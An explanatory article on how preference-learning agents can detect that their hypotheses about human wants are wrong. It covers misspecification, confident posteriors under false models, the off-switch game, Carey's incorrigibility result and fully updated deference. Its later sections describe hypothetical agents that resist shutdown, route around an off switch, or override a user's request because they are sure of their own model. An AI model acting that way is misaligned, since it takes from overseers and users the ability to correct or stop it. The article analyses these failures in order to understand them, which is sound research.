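# How a Learning Agent Can Detect That Its Hypotheses About Human Preferences Are Inadequate

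## How an agent learns preferences from a fixed set of hypotheses

In preference learning, an artificial intelligence agent infers what people want from what they do. Designers use it because people's wants are hard to write down in advance. A household robot or a booking assistant has to weigh many things at once, and a list of instructions nearly always leaves something out. So the designer gives the agent a range of goals that a person might have, and the agent narrows the range by watching the person choose, demonstrate, object or reach for the off switch. When the evidence is a person's behaviour over a series of steps, researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning, because the agent works backwards from the behaviour to the reward that explains it.

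If an agent's hypotheses don't include what the person wants, the agent won't find it however long it watches, and may attribute the mismatch to human error. Whether the agent can notice this, and can tell a flaw in its hypotheses from a mistake by the person, depends on the details of how it learns.

### Rewards, features and noisy choices

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir had the agent keep a probability for every candidate goal, an approach many later papers have adopted. They did this because behaviour rarely identifies a single goal. In their four-state example, at least three quite different goals explain the same actions.

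Each hypothesis is a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher when the person likes the outcome more. The hypotheses to which the agent gives nonzero probability form its hypothesis space, and its starting probabilities are its prior. After each observation, the agent updates its probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by that hypothesis's likelihood, the probability it gave to what the person did, and then rescales the results to sum to one. The new probabilities are the posterior. The hypothesis space and the agent's current probabilities over it make up its value model.

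To keep the space manageable, designers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured aspects of an outcome such as price or distance:

reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Each hypothesis is a weighted sum of the same features, so hypotheses differ only in their weights. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes this sum as a truncation, in which the designer keeps a few features from an infinite set that could express any preference.

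The agent also needs a rule that connects wanting to doing, since people do not always pick what they like best. The usual rule, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply to many kinds of human behaviour, is

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". To turn this into actual probabilities, one computes exp(β × reward) for every option open to the person and divides each result by the total. The number β is the rationality coefficient: how reliably the agent assumes that people act on their preferences. For two options whose rewards differ by 1, it works out as follows.

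| β | Probability of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so the agent can learn nothing from watching. As β grows without limit, the person always chooses the best option, and the agent can rule out any reward function under which another available option would have been better. For values in between, the person sometimes makes mistakes, which become less likely as the difference in reward between the options grows. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person settles, on average, for something close enough to the best; the looser the person's standard, the lower the β. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is meaningful only once the designer has fixed the scale of the weights, as Bobu and colleagues do.

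The formula covers much more than explicit choices from a list. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so Jeon and colleagues treat the act as a choice between the robot halting at that point and carrying on. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same expression for comparisons, physical corrections and emergency stops, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this model of the expert "standard". So a correction, meaning any human input that opposes what the agent did or proposed, enters the calculation as ordinary evidence about the reward, with no special authority.

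### One update, worked through

Suppose a meal-planning assistant scores meals only on price and preparation time, giving higher scores to cheaper and quicker meals. It has three hypotheses about its user: only price matters (weights 1 and 0), only time matters (0 and 1), or both matter equally (½ and ½). It initially assigns each hypothesis a probability of one third, and it assumes β = 2.

The assistant offers a lentil stew, which is cheap and slow (1 for price, 0 for speed), and a prawn stir-fry, which is expensive and quick (0 for price, 1 for speed). The user picks the stew. If only price matters, the stew is worth 1 and the stir-fry 0, so the probability of this choice was e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. Under the other two hypotheses, it was 0.5 and 0.12. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it assigned to the choice, then rescaling so the results sum to 1, gives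 the fourth column below. The last column shows the probabilities after a second choice of the same kind.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the stew | After one choice | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only price matters | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Both matter equally | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Only time matters | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of this assistant that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant receives three flights described by departure time, duration, number of stops and cost, recommends one, and then learns which one the user chose. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reuses the task and lists the possible weights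 for each feature as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Five possible weights for each of four features make 625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues use 624 possible users, presumably leaving out the one who is indifferent to all four features, and the assistant initially treats them as equally likely.

Language models can learn the procedure by imitation. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested a model trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes. It matched the assistant's recommendations 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a model trained on the users' true choices.

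### Ten meals, six rejections

Suppose the meal assistant suggests ten cheap, quick meals, one at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each. Each meal scores 1.1 on both scales, where 0 is the value of rejecting the meal and finding something else to eat. Because the weights in each hypothesis sum to 1, every meal is worth 1.1 under every hypothesis. With β = 2, the formula therefore gives each meal a 0.9 chance of acceptance.

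The user rejects the six salty meals and accepts the four that are not salty. But salt is not a feature, so the value model cannot distinguish a salty meal from any other.

What does the agent learn? Four acceptances and six rejections, in the order in which they came, had probability 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁶ under each hypothesis, or about one in 1.5 million. That is a tiny number, but it is the same tiny number three times over. When the agent rescales, it cancels. The posterior is a third, a third and a third, exactly where it stood before the first meal. (Had the meals differed in price and time, the probabilities would have moved, possibly to a confident false answer.)

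### Which hypothesis is true, and whether any is

The meal assistant is as uncertain as it could be about which of its three hypotheses is true, but it is certain that one of them is. Their probabilities sum to 1, which leaves no probability for a user who cares about anything else. Bobu and colleagues criticize methods that carefully track uncertainty over objectives for this same problem, because they treat human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct and never about whether any is. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, makes the general statistical point that a posterior shows only which parameter values are "less bad" than the others, and the least bad may still be poor.

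The assumption here is realizability, which *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, defines as the condition that the prior gives at least some probability to the process that generates the observations. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth". Some papers on preference learning state the condition explicitly. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), for example, assumes that the unknown reward function belongs to a known class, and contrasts this with assuming that the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to a known class while the reward may be anything.

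Bayesian learning still offers a guarantee without realizability. *Embedded Agency* explains that the agent's predictions can fall behind those of any hypothesis in the space by at most a fixed total, which depends only on that hypothesis's prior probability. For a hypothesis with a prior of one third, the total is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, however long the agent runs. But this only compares the agent with the hypotheses it has, and the meal assistant's best hypothesis predicts one rejection in ten. Other guarantees no longer hold, so the posterior may oscillate forever, the probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of hidden quantities may be poor. Poor estimates are the most serious problem here because a person's preferences are a hidden quantity.

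Statisticians call these situations M-closed, M-complete and M-open, terms that *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) takes from a 1994 book by Bernardo and Smith. In an M-closed problem, one of the listed models is the true process, but nobody knows which. In an M-complete problem, none of the listed models is the true process, but the analyst can still write down a fuller model that represents what she believes. In an M-open problem, she cannot write down such a model either. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) says that treating an M-complete problem as M-closed will often produce a biased predictor based on a wrong model.

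The meal assistant reasons as though its problem were M-closed. If its designer knows that people care about salt but left it out to simplify the arithmetic, the problem is actually M-complete. If nobody can write down what this user wants from dinner, it is M-open. Using probabilities at all is somewhat awkward outside the M-closed case, because it is hard to say what a prior of one third on a hypothesis means to someone who is sure the hypothesis is false. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports this awkwardness as the main objection to averaging over models in those cases.

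An agent also doesn't need strict realizability. No weighted sum matches a person's preferences exactly, and many errors do no harm. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) reports a test that froze three of the learner's weights at 1 when the true values were 8, 3 and 8. Performance barely suffered, because those three features played little part in the task. A hypothesis space is therefore inadequate, or misspecified, when none of its hypotheses comes close enough to the person's real preferences for the task at hand. The same space can be adequate for one task and inadequate for another. For example, the meal assistant would serve a user who avoids salt well if it only suggested desserts.

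### Four conditions that look the same from outside

An agent can make bad suggestions and get puzzling rejections even when its hypothesis space contains the person's real preferences, so these do not prove that the space is inadequate.

Noisy choice is the most obvious alternative explanation. The user may be tired, or may tap the wrong button. An agent can explain almost any record of behaviour by lowering its estimate of β. At β = 0, the meal assistant would expect five rejections in ten, so six would be unremarkable. Noise should not fall mainly on the salty meals, but separating the two explanations takes further tests. Bobu and colleagues concede that under their method a misspecified space can look like slight noise, and that the risk grows as the space becomes more expressive, since a richer space can come close to explaining more behaviour.

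The flight assistant shows how hard it can be to tell careless choices from inadequate hypotheses. Its accuracy approached 80 per cent after five rounds with simulated users but was substantially lower with 500 human participants. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to choices that did not fit the preferences participants had stated beforehand. Inattention may well explain the mismatch, but it would also appear if a participant's liking for flights were not a weighted sum of four features.

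An agent can also fail to learn a preference because it has too little data, even when its hypotheses include the right one. The ten meals were all both cheap and quick, so the assistant could not have learned from them whether price or time mattered more, even if the user cared about nothing else. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a way to find such gaps in demonstrations. Features that the demonstrator consistently attends to vary little between demonstrations, so the robot can ask about the features that vary widely, which the demonstrations leave open. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) aims its comparison questions at these features. Asking the user to choose between cheap slow meals and expensive quick ones would show whether price or time matters more, but it would not help the assistant learn about salt.

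The agent may instead have the right preferences in its hypothesis space but a wrong model of how people choose. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping and high prices. In one of their simulations, a person considered only routes that end at the goal, although a route that stopped short would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected the lava-free route, so it formed a very wrong belief about the reward, even though its prior included the true reward. In the worst cases, the robot's beliefs shift strongly toward the opposite of the truth.

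The harm from an error of this kind is disputed, or at least depends on the error. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small, maliciously chosen biases in behaviour can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, but that under reasonable assumptions the harm grows only in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, find that the noisy-choice formula is robust to at least moderate departures, and much more so than the assumption of perfect choice. Neither is robust to a wrong guess about how heavily the person discounts the future. In an example of this from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person heads for a modest reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond her horizon. A learner that assumes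 ordinary noise infers that the two rewards are about equally good.

Finally, the preferences may have changed. Ramachandran and Amir assume an expert whose behaviour follows the same rule throughout, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that alignment methods in general still model a person with one static reward function. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy meals, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If a user choosing meals gets a pay rise and stops caring about price, an agent that pools the old and new choices would find no single hypothesis that fits them well, although the hypothesis space contains both the old weights and the new ones. Carroll and colleagues stress that the agent's own behaviour may have caused the change, which makes change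 harder to handle than the other conditions in this respect.

### How deep the inadequacy goes

When the hypothesis space really is inadequate, the repair depends on how deep the fault lies. The shallowest fault is a missing feature, and adding that feature would make the space adequate. Salt is one example. Another comes from the work of Bobu and colleagues, in which a robot carries cups for someone who wants them kept close to the table, but the robot's model of what people care about does not include distance to the table.

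A wrong functional form is a more fundamental problem, because the formula has every relevant feature but combines them wrongly. Suppose the meal user likes cheap quick dinners on weekdays and expensive slow ones on special occasions, and dislikes the other two combinations. No weighted sum can express this, because the scores of the cheap quick meal and the expensive slow meal always add up to the same total as the scores of the other two, so the first two cannot both score higher than the other two. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* tests this type of mismatch, using a true reward that contains products of different variables and a learner whose formula includes only the square of each.

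Preferences about what happens over time can cause the same problem. If a user wants no dish twice in a week, a score for single meals cannot capture that preference, but a score for whole weeks can. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards that depend only on the current state cannot express some tasks, and gives algorithms that decide whether they can express a given task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) states the exact axioms that preferences must satisfy for such a reward to exist.

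In the most fundamental case, no single utility function describes the person's preferences, whatever its features and form. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises, covers preferences among lotteries, or gambles over a finite set of outcomes. The expected value of one utility function can reproduce a person's ranking of lotteries if and only if their preferences satisfy four axioms. One axiom rules out cycles. A user who prefers rice to noodles, noodles to soup and soup to rice violates it, because rice would need a higher utility than itself. Another axiom requires the person to be able to compare any two options, which people often cannot or will not do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions fail to represent human values in general and that people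 are not noisily rational.

Inadequacy at this level is also the easiest to mistake for noise. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the data used to align AI systems generally come from people who must state a preference between two options and cannot call them incomparable. A fully rational person who is forced to choose can appear only boundedly rational. If the meal assistant repeatedly asks its user to choose between the dish her children like and the one her grandmother used to make, her answers may well vary from week to week, and the assistant will lower its estimate of β.

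## What happens when every hypothesis is wrong

When all of an agent's hypotheses about a person's preferences are false, Bayes' rule still usually shifts nearly all the probability onto the one that best predicts the observations as they accumulate. The agent becomes confident in a false account of what the person wants, and the more confident it is, the less reason it has to accept a correction.

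### The closest hypothesis wins

"Least badly" has an exact meaning here. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a hypothesis's predictions are from the truth. If g(x) is the true probability of an observation x, and f(x) is the probability that the hypothesis gives it, then the divergence is

D = Σ g(x) × ln(g(x) / f(x))

where the sum runs over all possible observations. D is the average penalty per observation, on a logarithmic scale, for predicting with the hypothesis instead of with the truth. It is zero if the hypothesis gets every probability right, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

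Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when no hypothesis is true, the posterior still ends up confined, under certain conditions, to a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits him with the first study of this case, and with noticing that the set contains the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Often only one hypothesis has the smallest divergence, and that divergence can still be large.

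Each observation changes the log odds between two hypotheses by the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. On average, this change equals the difference between their divergences. After n observations, the expected log odds in favour of the closer hypothesis have grown by n times that difference, so they grow without limit unless the two hypotheses are equally close.

Take a fair coin, and an agent that considers only two possibilities, a 0.3 chance of heads and a 0.6 chance, which it initially treats as equally likely. The divergences are

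- for 0.3: ½ ln(0.5/0.3) + ½ ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.0872 nats per toss
- for 0.6: ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204 nats per toss

The hypothesis of 0.6 gains 0.0668 nats per toss on average.

| Tosses | Expected log odds for 0.6 over 0.3 | Corresponding odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3 nats | 28 to 1 |
| 100 | 6.7 nats | 790 to 1 |
| 200 | 13.4 nats | roughly 600,000 to 1 |

So after 200 tosses, a typical agent has almost ruled out 0.3 and is almost certain that the probability of heads is 0.6, which is false. In about 7 per cent of runs, the coin lands heads fewer than 90 times and the agent finds 0.3 more likely instead. More tosses eventually remove that risk, but only by making the agent more certain of 0.6.

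Some of the result's limits matter for an agent that learns preferences. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove a modern version for observations that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Their theorem requires the prior to put enough probability near the closest hypothesis and restricts how complex the hypothesis space can be. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that the usual condition on the prior is not enough by itself. Without suitable conditions, the posterior may never settle. Berk had already given an example of this, and *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a worse one, due to Grünwald and Langford. Their example has infinitely many hypotheses, and the posterior keeps most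 of its probability on a bad hypothesis forever, although which one keeps changing.

An assistant also breaks the assumption of independent draws, because its own suggestions determine what it observes next. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study learners who act on their beliefs and point out that their actions sometimes fail to converge. The hypothesis closest to the truth may change when the meal assistant offers different meals.

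Closeness in this sense also measures only how well a hypothesis predicts choices, averaged over the situations the agent has seen. The closest hypothesis can still lead to terrible decisions in a situation the agent has not seen.

### A confident mistake about dinner

The meal assistant learned nothing from six rejections when the ten meals it offered were equally cheap and quick. Suppose instead that the salty meals happen to be the quick ones. Six meals are salty and score 1.1 for speed and 0.2 for price. The other four are unsalted and score 0.2 for speed and 1.1 for price. As before, the user rejects all the salty meals and accepts the rest, and β is 2.

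| Hypothesis | Chance of rejecting each salty meal | Chance of accepting each unsalted meal | Probability after ten meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only price matters | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.987 |
| Both matter equally | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.013 |
| Only time matters | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.00005 |

The assistant is now 98.7 per cent sure that its user cares only about price, though she may not care about price at all. Its recommendations will still suit her fairly well as long as cheap meals happen to be unsalted, but once it finds a very cheap salty soup, it will confidently recommend that.

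### Why the posterior gives no warning

An agent whose hypotheses are all wrong need not be less confident than one that has the true hypothesis. In the coin example, a second agent has the candidates 0.5 and 0.323, so one of them is true. The divergence from a fair coin is zero for 0.5 and 0.0668 nats for 0.323. The difference is the same as for the first agent, so after 200 tosses the second agent also reaches odds of roughly 600,000 to 1, but in favor of the true hypothesis. Someone who saw only the two posteriors could not tell which agent had the true hypothesis.

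Large divergences are evidence that the hypotheses are inadequate, but the posterior depends only on the differences between the divergences. Any failure that all the hypotheses share therefore cancels out, as it did when all ten meals were equally cheap and quick.

Misspecification can even make an agent almost certain of one hypothesis when the data favour neither. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a fair coin and two candidates for its probability of heads, 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally wrong. A sensible agent would presumably stay near even odds. But after 1,000 tosses, a Bayesian agent gives one candidate, determined by chance, more than 99 per cent probability in 73 per cent of runs. After a million tosses, it does so in more than 99 per cent of runs.

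When Yang and Zhu replaced 0.4 with 0.42, which is slightly closer to the truth, the better candidate eventually won. But at 1,000 tosses, the worse one still had more than 99 per cent of the probability in 14.8 per cent of runs. Yang and Zhu conclude that the method can become overconfident before it becomes reliable. They think this probably explains the suspiciously high probabilities biologists often obtain for evolutionary trees.

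In real studies, near-certain conclusions can also change when the data are resampled. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) repeated a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the economy, in which one version had received a probability of 0.99, on 1,000 resampled datasets. In 35 per cent of them, one of the versions received a probability above 0.99, but which one it was varied among five. A brain-imaging study had given equally strong support to one region as the first to receive speech sounds, and some resamples of its data gave conclusive support to another region.

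An agent could resample its own records in the same way. This would reveal a near-tie between false hypotheses, because the winner would change from one resample to the next, but it would miss a false hypothesis that clearly beats the others. For example, with a typical record of 2,000 tosses and the candidates 0.3 and 0.6, nearly every resample favours 0.6. Oelrich and colleagues explain the difference with a formula for linear regression, in which the instability depends directly on how far the models are from each other and only indirectly on how far they are from the truth. They also warn that overconfidence is especially likely when the models are few and widely separated. The meal assistant's three hypotheses, two of which ignore a feature entirely, fit that description.

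### The off-switch game

How much harm a false belief does depends partly on whether the agent will let someone stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing her. It can announce the action and wait, which gives her the chance to switch it off. Or it can switch itself off. Both players receive the human's pay-off:

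| Robot's move | She would switch it off | She would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Write π(U) for the probability that she lets the robot go ahead. Its incentive to wait is then

E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The left-hand term is what it expects from waiting, and the right-hand term is the better of acting at once and switching itself off.

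If the human is rational, she permits the action exactly when U is not negative. Waiting then prevents the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, so it is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. If the robot is certain of U, the human can add nothing except errors, so waiting is optimal only if she is rational.

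The robot must also treat the human's decision as evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human with lightning, which might also switch a robot off but strikes regardless of whether the action is good. If the robot models her as a random event like lightning, waiting is never better than the best alternative.

Real people are somewhere between perfect judgement and lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is sure of what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving her an off switch would be irresponsible. For a noisy human, and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they obtain

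incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

π′(U) is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to permit the action as its value rises, so the left-hand term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions track what is good for her. The right-hand term is the robot's expected loss if her corrections were random. P(correction) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess.

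In a simpler case, suppose the meal assistant thinks a dish is worth 1 to its user with probability p, where p is at least a half, and −1 otherwise. With β = 2, it expects her to make the right decision about the dish 88 per cent of the time. Ordering at once is worth 2p − 1. Waiting for her approval is worth 0.88p − 0.12(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.12. Waiting is therefore better whenever p is below 0.88, which is when the assistant is less confident that the dish is good than that she will decide correctly.

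After the ten meals, the assistant was 98.7 per cent sure of a false hypothesis. If it is equally sure that she will like a cheap soup, it expects 0.97 from ordering at once and only 0.87 from asking. Suppose she manages to object anyway. Her refusal reduces the odds that the soup is right for her from 74 to 1 to about 10 to 1, which leaves the assistant 91 per cent sure that she has made a mistake. More meals of the same kind would make it surer still, and so less willing to ask. (In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot with missing features did become less obedient.)

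One remedy is to make the agent less certain about everything, but this makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who inflates a robot's uncertainty. The added uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait, but once it exceeded what the evidence justified, the robot produced less value. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that too little uncertainty makes an agent hard to correct and too much makes it ineffective. An agent should be as uncertain as the evidence warrants, but it cannot calculate that amount if its hypothesis space is inadequate.

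They left the effects of misspecification to later work. They also pointed out that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch, whereas a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore makes deference depend on where the agent can get its information, as well as on its calibration and the human's rationality. Deference can also depend on what each side can observe. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues in which private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

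### A sign error that no order can correct

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a robot's incentive to obey can disappear. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a family of games that includes the off-switch game. In these games, a human and a robot both want to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is.

In Carey's basic game, the robot chooses between two routes. The safe route is worth 1. The risky route is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which, so this route is worth either 2 or −50. The human recommends a route. The robot assumes she is nearly always right, updates its beliefs about θ, and then decides.

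In one game in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The risky route now appears to be worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the robot takes the risky route whatever the human recommends and whatever it believes about θ. In 5 per cent of games, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the robot's choice leads to a loss of 50. Averaged over all games, that is a loss of 2.5 per game. No game yields more than 2, so the human can expect a net loss whatever she does.

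Adding an off switch partway along the risky route does not help, because the robot calculates that shutting down is worth 0 and continuing is worth at least 2. The robot has the right prior over θ and can still learn about it, but no value of θ makes the risky route look bad, so the robot gives no probability to U being negative. It therefore fails the condition under which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot has a positive incentive to wait. Carey notes that their theorem assumes the robot's posterior is correct, and that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate can cause the same problem.

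Carey compares this with a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can now recommend the safe route and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. She earns 1 in the nine out of ten games where the formula is right and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. Even this fails if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the switch, because it expects a higher reward from taking it. Adjusting the reward doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A large bonus for shutting down also gives a robot with the correct formula an incentive to shut down. Carey also tried giving the robot, on shutdown, a reward equal to what it expected to earn by continuing. This worked when avoiding the switch slightly reduced the robot's reward, but failed when avoiding it slightly increased the reward.

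Another of Carey's examples shows how a test for a wrong model can fail. Milli and colleagues had proposed a safeguard in which the robot follows orders for a set number of steps, then checks how well its model predicts them. If the model predicts poorly, the robot obeys from then on. Carey imagines a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions appear perfectly accurate. It then starts acting on its own and chooses the bad action every time. The meal assistant would make the same mistake if its records listed the salted and unsalted versions of a lentil stew as one dish, because a user who always ordered the unsalted version would look perfectly predictable.

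One could object that a sign error is just a bug, and that bugs can ruin any design. Carey answers that a shutdown button is for occasions when everything else has gone wrong, so it should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, not on an entire prior and reward function. Some designs, including those in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), secure deference without relying on value uncertainty. The objection is also weaker when a feature is missing, because leaving out salt is an ordinary modelling decision, and a programmer who checked every line of the assistant's code would find no bug.

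### Fully updated deference

Carey's robots ignore orders because of an error in their formula. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues more generally that uncertainty about values would not ensure that an agent defers to humans, even if the agent learns well.

Suppose an agent has three candidate utility functions, each with a probability of one third, and no single outcome does well under all three. The agent starts to pursue the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that the first function is wrong, which leaves two, each with a probability of one half. If it carries on alone, it has to compromise between them and might achieve 50 per cent of what is possible under each. Shutting down is better, because the humans will then pursue the correct function, perhaps less skilfully, and achieve 70 per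 cent.

But the agent has another option. It can avoid shutdown, watch the humans until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that one itself. If it expects to achieve 95 per cent this way, it has no reason to let them switch it off. The argument has six premises:

1. The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected value under its beliefs about the correct utility function.
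2. It accepts shutdown only because people know something about that function that it does not.
3. It can learn what they know while it continues to run.
4. After learning it, the agent expects to do better than people would do without it.
5. The agent can foresee this before it has finished learning.
6. The function it ends up with is far from what people want.

The first five give the agent a reason to resist shutdown from the start, and the sixth makes its resistance harmful.

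Arbital considers whether a designer could block the learning step by making the agent believe that it cannot discover the correct function. This belief would conflict with the agent's reason for accepting shutdown, which is that it believes people act on the correct function. If they do, their behaviour reveals it. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve does not help either, because the agent averages over it and behaves as though it had one fixed utility function. The designer also cannot count on correcting the prior later, because by default an agent that expects to arrive at one set of values will resist a change that would lead it to another.

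According to Arbital, designers want an agent that takes an attempt to shut it down as a sign that its reasoning about values will go wrong even after it has learned from the attempt. Ordinary Bayesian agents instead update on the evidence and then trust the result. Arbital suggests that a solution might need a broader space of possible preference frameworks, or some recursive belief in the agent's own flaws, but does not supply either.

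Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an agent that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips but unsure which colour they want. When people try to stop it, it asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and goes ahead with red paperclips. The agent is uncertain and learns from people, but only about colour.

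### Which premise to reject

In the same article, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, discusses the argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell mainly disputes the premise that the agent ends up far from what people want. He says an agent can become certain of a very bad utility function only if its prior gave zero probability to everything better. He adds that a small omission may do little harm. If the best available function differs from the true one by 0.1 per cent, and maximising it gives people 99.9 per cent of the possible value, he thinks they are probably still much better off than they would be by their own efforts.

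Yudkowsky replies that any learning rule people now know how to state would end up far from human values. If someone found a rule that worked, the agent would be safe without an off switch, but it would still not let anyone switch it off or edit the rule.

Russell also questions whether the agent can continue learning without permission. Observing is an action, and people may have good reasons to stop it, for example if the robot is using scarce resources or standing on a railway line. Unless the agent is certain that observing is harmless, the off-switch theorem applies to observing as well, and the agent should ask for permission. This is a good objection to the simplest version of the argument, but it has the same weakness as the theorem, because an agent with an inadequate hypothesis space may be wrongly certain that observing is harmless.

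A related reply assumes that the true function is one of the agent's three candidates. If the agent refuses to shut down because it expects to do better than people under every candidate, it may be right, in which case people would want it to continue if they knew what it knows. Or it may be mistaken about the facts, and more capable agents should make fewer mistakes of that kind. On this view, fully updated deference is not a separate problem. The remaining risks are that the prior is inadequate and that competition leads developers to favour agents that act effectively over agents with well-calibrated beliefs. Like Russell's main objection, this reply rejects the premise that the agent's final values are far from people's own.

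The problem with this reply is that people want an off switch because the right function may be missing from the prior. If designers could write a prior that was sure to lead to human values given enough data, they would hardly need an off switch. They hoped that the agent's uncertainty about values would protect them if they failed to write such a prior, but the argument shows that it would not, at least once the agent has learned all it can. Someone who accepts this can still question whether present agents are anywhere near that stage, or can see far enough ahead to act as if they were. In the meantime, models of human preferences might improve as fast as agents become more capable.

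Astral Codex Ten says the crux is whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. For example, suppose an agent gives odds of 999 to 1 that its user prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, and then she asks for chocolate. The agent assumes that everyone who prefers chocolate asks for it, and that one in twenty people who prefer vanilla also ask for chocolate, because of a bias against admitting to such plain tastes. The request therefore reduces the odds to about 50 to 1, and the agent serves vanilla.

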